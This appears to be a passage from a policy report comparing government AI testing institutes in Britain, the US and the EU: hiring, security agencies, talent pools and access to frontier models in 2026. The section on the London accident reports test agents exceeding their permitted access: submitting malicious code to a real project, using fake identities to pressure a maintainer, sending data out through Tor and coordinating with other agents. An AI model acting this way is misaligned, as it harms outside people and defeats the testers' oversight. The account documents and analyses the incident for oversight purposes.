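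Britain has conflict-of-interest rules for people in government and separate rules on the jobs they take afterwards. The Civil Service Commission began handling applications from the most senior leavers in October 2025 and considered 20 cases in about seven weeks, according to *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends* (Owen, 2025). Most of AISI's testers are not that senior, so if they left for a laboratory, the move would get less independent scrutiny. The Zero Energy report was tough on OpenAI, where Leung and Irving both used to work, but one report can't rule out softer treatment elsewhere.

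Exceptions also make government hiring less fair, since open competition is meant to keep bias out. In 2023–24, departments appointed 6,977 of their 98,328 recruits by exception, about 7%, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024). The Commission ran the review after several appointments in the summer of 2024 attracted public interest. It found that most departments had sound processes, but some couldn't explain why they hadn't held a competition or how they had found the person they appointed.

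AISI's parent department, DSIT, also used exceptional appointments. Its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request counted 16 in July and August 2024 and stated that many of the department's recent ones were technical staff for the institute. A row over a political appointment could therefore have damaged AISI's recruitment as well. But the Civil Service Commission responded by asking departments for better records and tougher internal checks. By March 2026, just over half had fully adopted its recommendations and the rest had partly adopted them, according to its *Appointments by Exception Delegated to Departments* (2026).

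AISI uses hiring exceptions but keeps most of what makes a competition fair, because it advertises many of its technical jobs publicly and gives candidates technical tests. A researcher who never saw a job advertised because AISI approached someone else directly might still think the process unfair.

### Whether sponsors obtain the flexibility

Political sponsors helped AISI get its special treatment. The business case for class approvals relied on an "urgent strategic goal", and Leung calls the institute one of the government's highest-priority programmes. She also became the prime minister's AI adviser, reporting directly to him and to the technology secretary, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser*. An obscure unit with the same staffing problem would have found it harder to prove urgency.

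But section 12 was available to every department for more than a decade before AISI existed, and the Commission that applies it is independent of ministers. Of the 461 requests it considered in 2024–25, the Commission approved 421 as submitted and refused only eight. AISI may have benefited less from special treatment than from having people who knew what to ask for and were willing to report on the results.

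The timing suggests that sponsorship and flexible rules mattered at different stages. AISI already had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, and it first approached the Commission about class approvals that year. The prime minister's backing, Hogarth's contacts and case-by-case exceptions seem to have been enough to start the team. A routine procedure would have mattered more as the team grew past 100, because Downing Street staff could not personally recruit that many engineers.

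The American case shows that flexible rules achieve little without money. The US center can hire directly and has its own pay system, but its budget would cover at most nine more people, even if it bought no computing. Reforms like Britain's would probably do more in Japan, where funding has grown faster than hiring.

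## The case for security agencies and a security framing

A testing institute has less recruiting to do if other parts of government already employ some of the experts it needs. Britain and the United States have employed codebreakers, hackers and weapons scientists for decades, in buildings designed for secret work. Some people who credit national security with the two countries' lead in testing argue that this expertise gave them a head start. Others argue that calling AI a security matter makes money and secrecy easier to get and companies more willing to cooperate. The evidence for the first explanation is considerably better than the evidence for the second.

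### What the agencies contribute

Most of the British roles below appear in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, and many of the American ones in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

| Agency | Existing expertise | Part in testing AI |
|---|---|---|
| National Cyber Security Centre (UK) | Defending networks | Advises on cyber tests and on the security of the institute's own systems |
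| Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (UK) | Military science, including chemical and biological threats | Helps assess scientific abilities that have both civilian and military uses |
| Home Office (UK) | Crime | Studies criminal misuse jointly with the institute |
| National Security Agency (US) | Codebreaking, hacking, foreign networks | Helps run the classified cyber tests; its director decides which models the June 2026 order covers |
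| Energy Department laboratories (US) | Nuclear weapons | Ten of them joined the interagency taskforce |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (US) | Protecting power grids, hospitals and similar services | Taskforce member; helps run the classified cyber tests |

The UK institute can work with GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, through the agency's public-facing arm, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The government has said little about what the rest of GCHQ contributes.

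The US center has chaired the American taskforce, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), since November 2024. Its members develop test methods and carry out joint red teaming on subjects from radiological weapons to conventional military power, and by May 2026 they came from more than 10 agencies. The taskforce lets the center, which has 34 staff, consult weapons physicists without hiring them. The national laboratories are particularly valuable partners because, as CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* explains, they developed the atomic bomb and remain central to the American nuclear deterrent.

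Membership doesn't guarantee access to a model. The infrastructure agency was a founding member, but it was still waiting for Mythos Preview when the NSA and the US center already had it, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

### Why some tests need secret knowledge

If a model explains how to make a pathogen more dangerous, much of its answer may repeat textbooks, so the person grading it has to know which step amateurs usually get wrong and whether the model got it right. Defence scientists study these steps to protect against them. Governments keep much of this work secret because a list of the hardest steps with correct answers would help an attacker.

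With nuclear weapons there is also a legal barrier. American law treats information about weapon design as secret even if a private person works it out, so a company can't simply write its own answer key for testing a model. A Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) essay cites access to national security information as a reason government institutes can do tests that developers can't.

Routine testing requires less classified knowledge. The UK institute gets useful results from questions about a harmless virus, and Zero Energy mostly required skilled security engineers, some of them from a private firm. Classified knowledge is probably decisive for a few very grave questions, such as whether a model has worked out non-public information about a nuclear weapon.

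Security agencies also want the models for their own work. "We want access to all the models," Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said on 27 August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026). He may have meant testing unreleased models or using finished ones, and he didn't say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased one. Officials have told reporters that the NSA uses a version of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to judge how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

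The NSA must be learning a lot from this work about what the model can do. But because the agency wants good hacking tools, it may not be the best judge of whether one should go on sale. In May, before the order settled the NSA's role, officials were arguing over whether spy agencies or the Commerce Department should evaluate models. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reported that Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, wanted both involved but said it would be "insane" to deny the NSA early access.

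The resulting programme also has a large gap. The White House told developers in August that the programme would not include open-weight models. The NSA can download these models after release like anyone else, but by then nobody can recall them.

### The accident in London

In July 2026 the UK institute had the kind of accident that secure facilities are meant to prevent. It was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, in a total of 122 runs of seven models. The testers switched off the developers' cyber safeguards and gave the agents open internet access so the agents could download the tools a human attacker would use.

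On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created fake online identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute shut down the runs within an hour of the alert.

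The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, published in August, counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In one case an agent posted public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The investigators found no resulting harm but admitted that several cases came close to causing it.

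The agents misused an internet connection that the testers had given them, so none of them broke out of the test environment. The institute had judged the risk of that access acceptable with weaker models and did not revisit the decision quickly enough. Nobody had built a way to monitor the runs live. Some prompts were also faulty and led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable by the intended route, although agents sometimes misbehaved even with correct instructions.

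The AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. With support from the NCSC, it tightened control of internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs evaluations. It resumed most testing around the end of September, about two months after the alert, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AI Security Institute, 2026). Six weeks later it tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy without internet access.

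The institute had been working with a national cyber agency for well over a year, but this did not prevent the accident. The mistake was an ordinary one about network settings, and avoiding it required no secret knowledge. The problem was not limited to government either. OpenAI (2026) stated on 4 August that two outside testing partners, presumably including the institute, had seen its models go beyond their intended limits.

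The NCSC's help probably mattered more in the recovery. A government without such an agency could hire a security firm, but it would then have to persuade developers to trust it with unprotected models again based on a contractor's assurances.

### Strong agencies without well-known testers

Security expertise alone is not enough to lead a country to test frontier models in public view. Canada, Australia and New Zealand have capable signals agencies and belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance with Britain and the United States. Israel is one of the world's strongest cyber powers. None of the four is known for testing unreleased models as Britain is.

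CEPA's essay lists Israel among the countries that have set up an institute since 2024 but doesn't describe what the institute does. Israel may well test models in secret, so the thin public record is weak evidence about its abilities. Canada and Australia are a little clearer because both governments have announced institutes and budgets. A signals agency can review a simulated network, but another team has to build it and obtain a model to run on it.

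### Two institutes lose the word "safety"

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, including fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and Kyle instructed it to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

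Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that its focus had been on security "from the start". That is mostly fair, though one of his taskforce's demonstrations at Bletchley was about class bias. The name change narrowed the institute's peripheral work but left its main subjects unchanged. These still included loss of human control, which Kyle, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, called a catastrophe to avoid "at all costs".

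On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name that drops "safety" without adding "security". He complained that "censorship and regulations" had long operated "under the guise of national security". The mandate in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) is still largely about security. The center is to search for back doors in rival countries' models and run unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks". The examples given include cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, but not loss of control.

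Lutnick also told the center to guard American technology against "burdensome" foreign regulation, so it now advocates abroad for the companies whose models it examines.

Carvao (2025) saw the American change as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. A statement quoted in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* described it as the same core mission under a new name. The center went on to complete more than 40 evaluations, which supports the second reading, at least for the first year. By October 2026 it had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

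### Money and access after the renamings

Neither budget rose sharply. Britain planned a slight cut from 2026/27, and Congress gave the US center no more for fiscal 2026 than the most it could have received two years earlier. The clearest increase was Britain's extra £120 million, which came 20 months after the renaming and followed a summer of break-ins by AI agents.

Access did grow, but it is hard to attribute that growth to the new names. Both bodies had tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before changing their names. The US center's three newest agreements came eleven months after it was renamed, but weeks after Mythos alarmed officials. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) placed the agreements in that context. The models' capabilities seem to explain these agreements better than the center's new name does.

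A more modest version of the claim holds up better. A tester that has promised not to rule on political bias is less threatening to a company, and Kyle assured developers that testing was "not a barrier to market access". In the British press release, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised continued cooperation. The NSA also kept experimental use of Mythos while the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court, which suggests that a company may make exceptions for a security agency even during a serious quarrel with its government. But parts of the agency temporarily lost Mythos 5 during the June export dispute, so its access was not secure either.

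### What secrecy and a narrower mandate cost

American officials used security as a reason to keep information from the public. In June, they told the US center to stop publishing, amid worry that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that this was meant as a pause while officials put the new executive order into effect.

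Ted Budd, the Republican senator who questioned the pause, supports a role for the NSA. His office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) argues for publishing because the center's published work on security flaws in the Chinese company DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid them. A classified report would not have reached those businesses.

By November the center still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials had also recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. Some of the center's joint work still came out through a private partner, Scale AI, which published DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry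 risks, in October, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

Developers may not see the results of the classified tests, because the June order has officials share those assessments only "as appropriate". Joining the programme is voluntary, but the NSA can still label a model as covered. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, objecting that "you can't decline the label". The threshold for that label is secret, whereas Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the EU publishes the criteria it uses to classify AI systems. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model to score just below the threshold, but also makes it hard for outsiders to tell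 whether the threshold is sensible.

Britain shows that a security institute can be fairly open. It published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, and gave a detailed account of its own accident. But Kyle said in Munich that he could not publicly discuss the results of the wider testing he had ordered, though Britain would share them with allies.

The harms that Britain dropped from the institute's remit are a separate problem. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, was "deeply concerned" by the change, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the parliamentary science committee that his department was dealing with bias through a grant competition and its work on AI assurance. Those programmes may be useful,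 but neither is known to have access to models before release. If a new model gives worse advice to poorer users, the government will probably find out only after its release.

### Unequal treatment of allies

Security ties help some allies much more than others. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the UK institute, told CEPA that its partnership with the American government was "very robust" and rested on Britain's place in the Five Eyes. But the alliance can't be the whole explanation. The New York Times reported that when Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release in the spring, the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, even though Canada and Australia are also in the Five Eyes.

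The five countries' public cooperation is mostly ordinary cyber defence. The heads of their cyber agencies have jointly called on organisations to adopt basic security measures, which is useful advice but does not give Canada or Australia a model to test. The countries may exchange results privately, but a smaller ally would still depend on what a larger one chooses to share.

Even Britain's position is less secure than Bradley suggested. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes its early access as under threat. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly planned to withhold new models from the institute after an American request. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that tests of the latest models were under way, following work with the developers and the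 US government. An ally's testers may therefore need the US government's agreement as well as the company's.

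## The case for local talent

Permission to test a new model is useful only to a government that has people who can test it. On the local-talent view, those people live in a few cities, and a government based anywhere else will struggle to hire them. Britain was lucky that London is one of those cities. Google DeepMind had been there for 13 years when Britain's taskforce started in 2023, and Oxford and Cambridge are each about an hour away by train.

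*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) makes a similar argument about building AI. When talented researchers leave for a technology hub, their home country loses capacity, while the hub's companies attract still more talent and money. Many of these researchers could also test models, so a country that can't keep them would probably struggle to staff a testing institute.

### What evaluators need to know

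Machine-learning engineers run the model, connect it to software tools and get the best performance out of it. If they do this badly, a dangerous model can look harmless. Security specialists build realistic networks for the model to attack, while biologists and chemists judge whether its advice would work in a laboratory.

A testing team also needs people who can design experiments. Ilott and Leung compare the UK institute's uplift studies to randomised controlled trials, with novices or computer science undergraduates as subjects. Someone has to choose a fair comparison group and decide what counts as success. Cyber tests need similar care. An AI Security Institute advertisement live in November 2026, *Expression of Interest- Cyber & Autonomous Systems Team*, lists checking unexpected behaviour, such as models cheating in evaluations, among the team's possible daily tasks.

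No single person needs all these skills, but a team that has them is hard to assemble. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so few people have worked closely with one before its release. A university biologist may know a great deal about pathogens but have no experience getting a model to perform as well as it can.

Technology companies also pull AI workers out of other industries. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) found that in 2022, AI workers leaving manufacturing, healthcare, finance and consumer industries went to technology firms more often than the moves of other workers in those sectors would predict. Government recruiters face the same competition from technology companies as hospitals and banks do.

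### Counting AI researchers by country

The main datasets count groups much broader than frontier-model testers. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, comes closest to counting researchers. It uses data from the company Zeki, which identifies people by what they have produced, such as research, datasets and new models. The data cover 21 countries but leave out China. The last column below shows each country's 2025 total multiplied by the share with PhDs.

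| Country | AI authors and inventors | Share with a PhD | Approximate number with a PhD |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 42% | 93,000 |
| India | 50,460 | 19% | 9,300 |
| Germany | 48,520 | 26% | 12,500 |
| UK | 34,370 | 51% | 17,600 |
| Canada | 31,450 | 37% | 11,500 |
| France | 18,820 | 41% | 7,700 |
| Singapore | 6,610 | 36% | 2,400 |

Of these seven countries, Britain ranks fourth by total number of AI authors and inventors but second by number of PhD holders, though far behind the United States. A doctorate is a rough sign of research training, although testers don't need one and many good security engineers don't have one. Singapore has the most AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people, at about 110, compared with 76 in Canada, 50 in Britain and 27 in France.

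The *Global Tech Talent Guidebook 2025* (2025), from the commercial property firm CBRE, counts LinkedIn members in technology jobs who said they had AI or machine-learning skills. It puts Britain's total at 72,000, about twice Stanford HAI's figure, and India's at 375,000, more than seven times Stanford HAI's figure for India. Most of India's AI workforce probably uses the technology without publishing research or building new models.

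Estimates for China are harder to compare with the rest. CBRE had no LinkedIn data for the country and estimated its AI workforce at 250,000 to 300,000. Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* (2025) reported on a study that counted 30,000 AI researchers in China and found far fewer in its nearest rivals. Stanford HAI counts seven times that number in the United States, so the study must have used a much narrower definition.

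### Counting AI workers by city

City figures matter more for this explanation because people apply for jobs they can commute to. The table uses CBRE's counts, with newer American and Canadian figures from CBRE's *Bay Area's AI Job Growth Offsets Broader Tech Pullback* (2026). Montreal, Singapore and Brussels presumably had at most 18,000 AI workers each, because they were outside CBRE's top 15 cities and the 15th had 18,000. The table includes Washington and Brussels because the American and EU testers work in or near them.

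| City | AI-skilled workers, January 2025 | AI-skilled workers, June 2026 | All technology workers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengaluru | 94,000 | Unknown | More than 1 million |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 71,000 | 98,699 | 300,000–500,000 |
| London | 33,000 | Unknown | 300,000–500,000 |
| Paris | 26,000 | Unknown | 300,000–500,000 |
| Toronto | 22,000 | 33,419 | 300,000–500,000 |
| Montreal | 18,000 or fewer | Unknown | 150,000–200,000 |
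| Singapore | 18,000 or fewer | Unknown | 200,000–300,000 |
| Beijing | Unknown | Unknown | More than 1 million |
| Washington | 20,000 | 33,515 | 200,000–300,000 |
| Brussels | 18,000 or fewer | Unknown | Under 100,000 |

Bengaluru's lead shows that counting workers with self-reported AI skills is a weak measure, because India does not have a better supply of testers than California. The Bay Area's advantage is that it has OpenAI, Anthropic and two of the top five American university AI programmes. It has also attracted 80% of American venture capital for AI since 2020, according to CBRE's *Which markets have the most Tech Talent specializing in Artificial Intelligence?* (2026).

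London has less than half as many AI workers as the Bay Area but an unusual range of other experts. Rodríguez-Pose, Xiang and Lee (2025), in *Finding stars*, mapped the world's top 200,000 scientists in all fields, using an index that combines the number of researchers with the impact of their work. London, New York, Boston and the Bay Area together had 12% of these scientists. That should help an institute that needs biologists and chemists as well as programmers, although many of them will have no interest in testing AI.

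Paris dominates AI research in the EU. AI World (2026) put its research output for 2025 at 891, about three times that of Madrid in second place. AI World also found that Beijing, like Paris and San Francisco, has both strong research and heavy investment, with $4.4 billion of AI funding in 2025. Beijing's researchers are a resource for the Chinese government, but few other governments could clear them for sensitive work.

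Toronto has a longer history in AI than most cities. Geoffrey Hinton did much of the early work on neural networks there, and the Vector Institute, founded in 2017, supports hundreds of AI researchers. But *Toronto's AI Advantage* (Wolfe, Bhada and Vinodrai, 2026) found a shortage of mid-level and senior people, which forces growing companies to recruit from the United States. A new testing institute would want the same people, because it would have few experienced staff to train beginners.

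A government can get some expertise from people who live abroad. Yoshua Bengio, Montreal's best-known AI researcher, chaired the international scientific report on AI safety that Britain commissioned and joined the UK institute's advisory board. But he was advising, and an adviser in Montreal can't run a week of tests on a secure system in London.

### Where the British institute found its people

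The UK's AI Security Institute says four people led its research in May 2024. Geoffrey Irving and Jade Leung had both worked at OpenAI, and Irving had also worked at Google DeepMind. Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal were Oxford academics. The government had earlier hired Nitarshan Rajkumar, who came from a PhD. These biographies fit the local-talent view well, but leaders' backgrounds are weak evidence about those of the hundred or so current technical staff, and the institute said it was recruiting worldwide.

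Its recruits have to come to Britain. The cyber team's advertisement offers a central London office or, in some cases, a government building in one of six other British cities, and allows only occasional remote work from abroad. Applying is therefore easier for an engineer already in London, who would not have to uproot a family, than for one in Toronto.

London also has organisations that train people for this kind of work. GovAI, which researches how to govern AI, moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross in April 2025. Its three-month fellowships drew 18,000 applications that year, up from 9,700 in 2024, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It took about 80 fellows across London and Washington, or fewer than one in 200 applicants. Some of that year's fellows went on to the UK institute, and others to Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

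GovAI mostly trains policy researchers. They might work out how someone could misuse a model in a biological attack, but most couldn't build a test network, so GovAI's programmes help fill only some of the institute's vacancies. The programmes are also expensive, and philanthropists pay for much of the work. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, about twice the 2026 budget of South Korea's safety institute.

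The British network is small enough for many of its members to meet in one room. In November 2025 GovAI held an event to mark two years since the Bletchley summit. The speakers included Leung, the minister for AI, a senior Google DeepMind researcher and Rajkumar, who by then worked on international policy at Anthropic. Such contacts make it easier to hear about jobs and candidates than advertisements alone do. They also make it easier for people at the companies to influence former colleagues who now test the companies' models.

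### An office in San Francisco

In May 2024 the British government announced that the institute would open its first overseas office in San Francisco that summer. A research director would lead a team of technical staff there, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute to set up in San Francisco*. The AI Security Institute's *Announcing our San Francisco office* gave three reasons: to hire more top talent, to work closely with the American institute and to get more involved with other AI researchers. The second reason is a little odd because the American institute had its headquarters on the other side of the country.

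The plan supports the local-talent view, because even an institute in London thought it worth going where more of the experts lived. It also suggests that a country with money but too few experts at home could do the same.

But a foreign government struggles to compete there. The average technology worker in the Bay Area earns $195,142, slightly more than the institute's top technical salary. By November 2026 the cyber team's advertisement no longer offered San Francisco as a location. The institute may still have staff there, but the Bay Area does not seem to have become a second place to recruit, at least for that team.

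### Maryland and Brussels

The US center is headquartered at a government campus in Maryland, near Washington. Washington had about three-fifths as many AI-skilled workers as London in January 2025, so the center has a substantial local pool to recruit from. But competition for those workers was fierce. Job advertisements equalled 17% of Washington's AI workforce, by far the highest share among CBRE's top 15 cities, compared with 7% in London.

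Many of Washington's AI workers probably have the wrong experience for examining frontier AI. About 31% of them work in professional and business services, presumably including many government contractors, while the frontier laboratories are in California. The center still recruited Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI. Its budget leaves little room for more staff, so a shortage of candidates can't be the main reason it is so small.

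Brussels is a better example of a government in the wrong place. It has far fewer technology workers than London or Paris and was not among the EU's five leading cities for AI research in 2025. Paris is less than an hour and a half away by train, but a researcher there would still usually have to move or commute a long way. The AI Office can attract people from outside, since it found its lead scientific adviser in Oxford. Its nationality rules and fixed pay make it hard to tell how much of its recruitment trouble is due to its location.

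### Did the talent or the institute come first?

London had AI researchers well before the institute existed, yet the department responsible for AI had only one AI researcher on staff in June 2023. The local pool helps explain how the government could hire so quickly once it decided to, but politicians made that decision and supplied the money.

The institute has since made London more attractive to people who want to work on AI safety. GovAI came to the city almost two years after the taskforce began, and it values being close to the British government and other organisations. Applications to GovAI nearly doubled that year, though interest in AI was growing everywhere.

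It is harder to show that the institute has created new firms. Rajkumar moved to Anthropic, which already existed. The institute's grants may help outside researchers start companies, but funding a research project does not in itself create a new employer.

Migration figures are consistent with London gaining ground, but they don't show that the institute is responsible. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. In its data for 2025, Britain had the second-largest net inflow, while Canada and India lost more people than they gained. But the institute's technical staff make up only about 0.3% of Britain's AI authors and inventors, too few to have much effect on a national total.

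That small percentage is also a problem for the local-talent view. A hundred testers would be about 0.3% of Canada's AI authors and inventors, 0.5% of France's and 1.5% of Singapore's. Singapore might find that difficult, particularly if it needed people with experience of frontier models, but Canada and France have small institutes despite having plenty of AI talent. A single Canadian bank, RBC, has an AI team of 550 people, according to Wolfe and colleagues, several times the technical staff of the UK institute.

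## Who got to test new models in 2026

In 2026 developers had to decide, model by model, which governments could examine their newest work, and several of those decisions became public disputes. The decisions help show which kind of leverage gets a government access, because the three main governments involved had different kinds. The developers are based in the United States. The EU has a large market and, since August, the power to enforce its rules on the companies. Britain has none of these advantages, but its institute runs tests that developers seem to value. If companies mostly yield to one kind of leverage, the government that has it should have got access to new models first and kept it.

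### The record, model by model

The table covers access by government bodies and leaves out models they could buy. "Unknown" means no public account confirms or rules out access. Secret access is possible, especially in the United States.

| Model and launch | United States | United Kingdom | EU | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April, selected partners only | NSA using it by May | Published results on 13 April; tested a newer version by mid-May | None; invitation around 1 June | None known |
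| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 9 June | Before launch | Before launch; suspended on 12 June; Mythos 5 running again by 28 July | ENISA testing Mythos 5 by 10 September | None known |
| GPT-5.6, limited launch 26 June, wide launch July | Asked for the limited launch; tests unknown | Apparently before launch | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September, US organisations only | Reportedly yes | Not before launch | None as of 10 September | None known |
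| GPT-6 Astra, around early September | Unknown | Before launch | ENISA had it by 10 September | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, 22 September | Wanted to test first | White House asked OpenAI to hold them back; request reportedly dropped by 11 October | Unknown | Unknown |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | Unknown | Before launch, 10–13 November | Unknown | Unknown |

The last column of the table is almost empty. By mid-July Anthropic had given about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries access to Mythos models through Project Glasswing, its programme for defending important software. Some of them may be government bodies, but an organisation that uses Mythos to fix its own software isn't examining the model on the public's behalf.

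### The EU asks for Mythos

In April, Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too capable for general release and offered it only to the Glasswing partners, which included no EU body. On 6 May Lucilla Sioli, who directs the EU AI Office, told a committee of the European Parliament that talks with Anthropic had not led to access. Her staff had analysed the model anyway, presumably from published material, and found "significant capabilities".

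Anthropic had just declined to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responded that the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed" once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August.

George Osborne, a former British chancellor who led OpenAI's talks with the Commission, wrote to offer it access to a new model that could find and exploit security flaws. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Osborne also said OpenAI had started contacting member states. No law required the offer, but OpenAI had reasons to make it. Its main rival was annoying a regulator that both companies would face in August, and the European institutions and utilities that Osborne was offering to help defend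 are also potential customers.

Anthropic made its own offer about three weeks later, telling the Commission over the last weekend of May that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA had less than two weeks to accept before the American export order of 12 June cut off foreign users. On 1 July, the day after the controls ended, the Commission confirmed that the offer "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access". It promised to "intensify" the talks, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

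Relations were still poor two weeks later. The Parliament's committee had invited Anthropic's head of public policy to a hearing on 14 July, but the company sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff. In *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*, White quotes the Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak as saying that "Anthropic doesn't care about Europe". Greenberg said the company was working with the American government on a lasting framework for customers and governments around the world. Sioli told members that a new EU action plan on cybersecurity and AI included a blueprint for organising access to models and choosing trusted users.

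On 10 September Regnier announced that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. The announcement came three months after the first partners got the model, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026), and five months after the Commission first had reason to want a Mythos model. Anthropic had launched the successor, Mythos 5.1, nine days earlier, but ENISA did not get it. The agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

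Two American companies treated the same European agency quite differently in the same summer. Both eventually shared models with ENISA, which defends networks and cannot fine the companies. There is no public sign that the AI Office has received a restricted model of its own.

### Britain has to wait

Britain started the year in a much better position. On 13 April the UK institute published its assessment of Mythos Preview, calling the model "a step up over previous frontier models" (MLex, *Claude Mythos a 'step up' from previous AI models, UK regulator finds*). The model had completed a 32-step simulated network attack in three of ten attempts. A month later the institute was testing a newer version (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*), so Anthropic had given it access more than once.

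The institute also tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their launch. Anthropic's safety document for the two models, *System Card* (2026), has four sections on the British tests, covering cyber abilities, the strength of the safeguards, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and how well people can monitor the models' reasoning.

The June export order stopped British access as well. Downing Street spent days lobbying for an exemption, but a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. American officials indicated that any relaxation would probably apply to everyone, and the controls ended for all countries on 30 June. The institute was running Mythos 5 again by 28 July, the day of its accident with unsupervised agents and about six weeks before ENISA got the model.

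On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without first giving the institute access. The Financial Times reported that this had never happened with a major model before, and that comparable American organisations did get access. British officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American AI companies, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The contents page of the *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 is consistent with the Financial Times report, since it no longer lists the four British sections. The evaluation group METR still took part in outside testing, and a contractor called Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking the safeguards of Fable 5.1, the version on general sale.

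The British government did not criticise Anthropic in public. The Cabinet Office said that the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release only the previous week, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

On 22 September President Trump met Andy Burnham, by then the British prime minister, at the United Nations. That day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.

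The White House asked for a US review of new models before the UK AI Security Institute tested them. A senior American official told Politico this was "because they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, and that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

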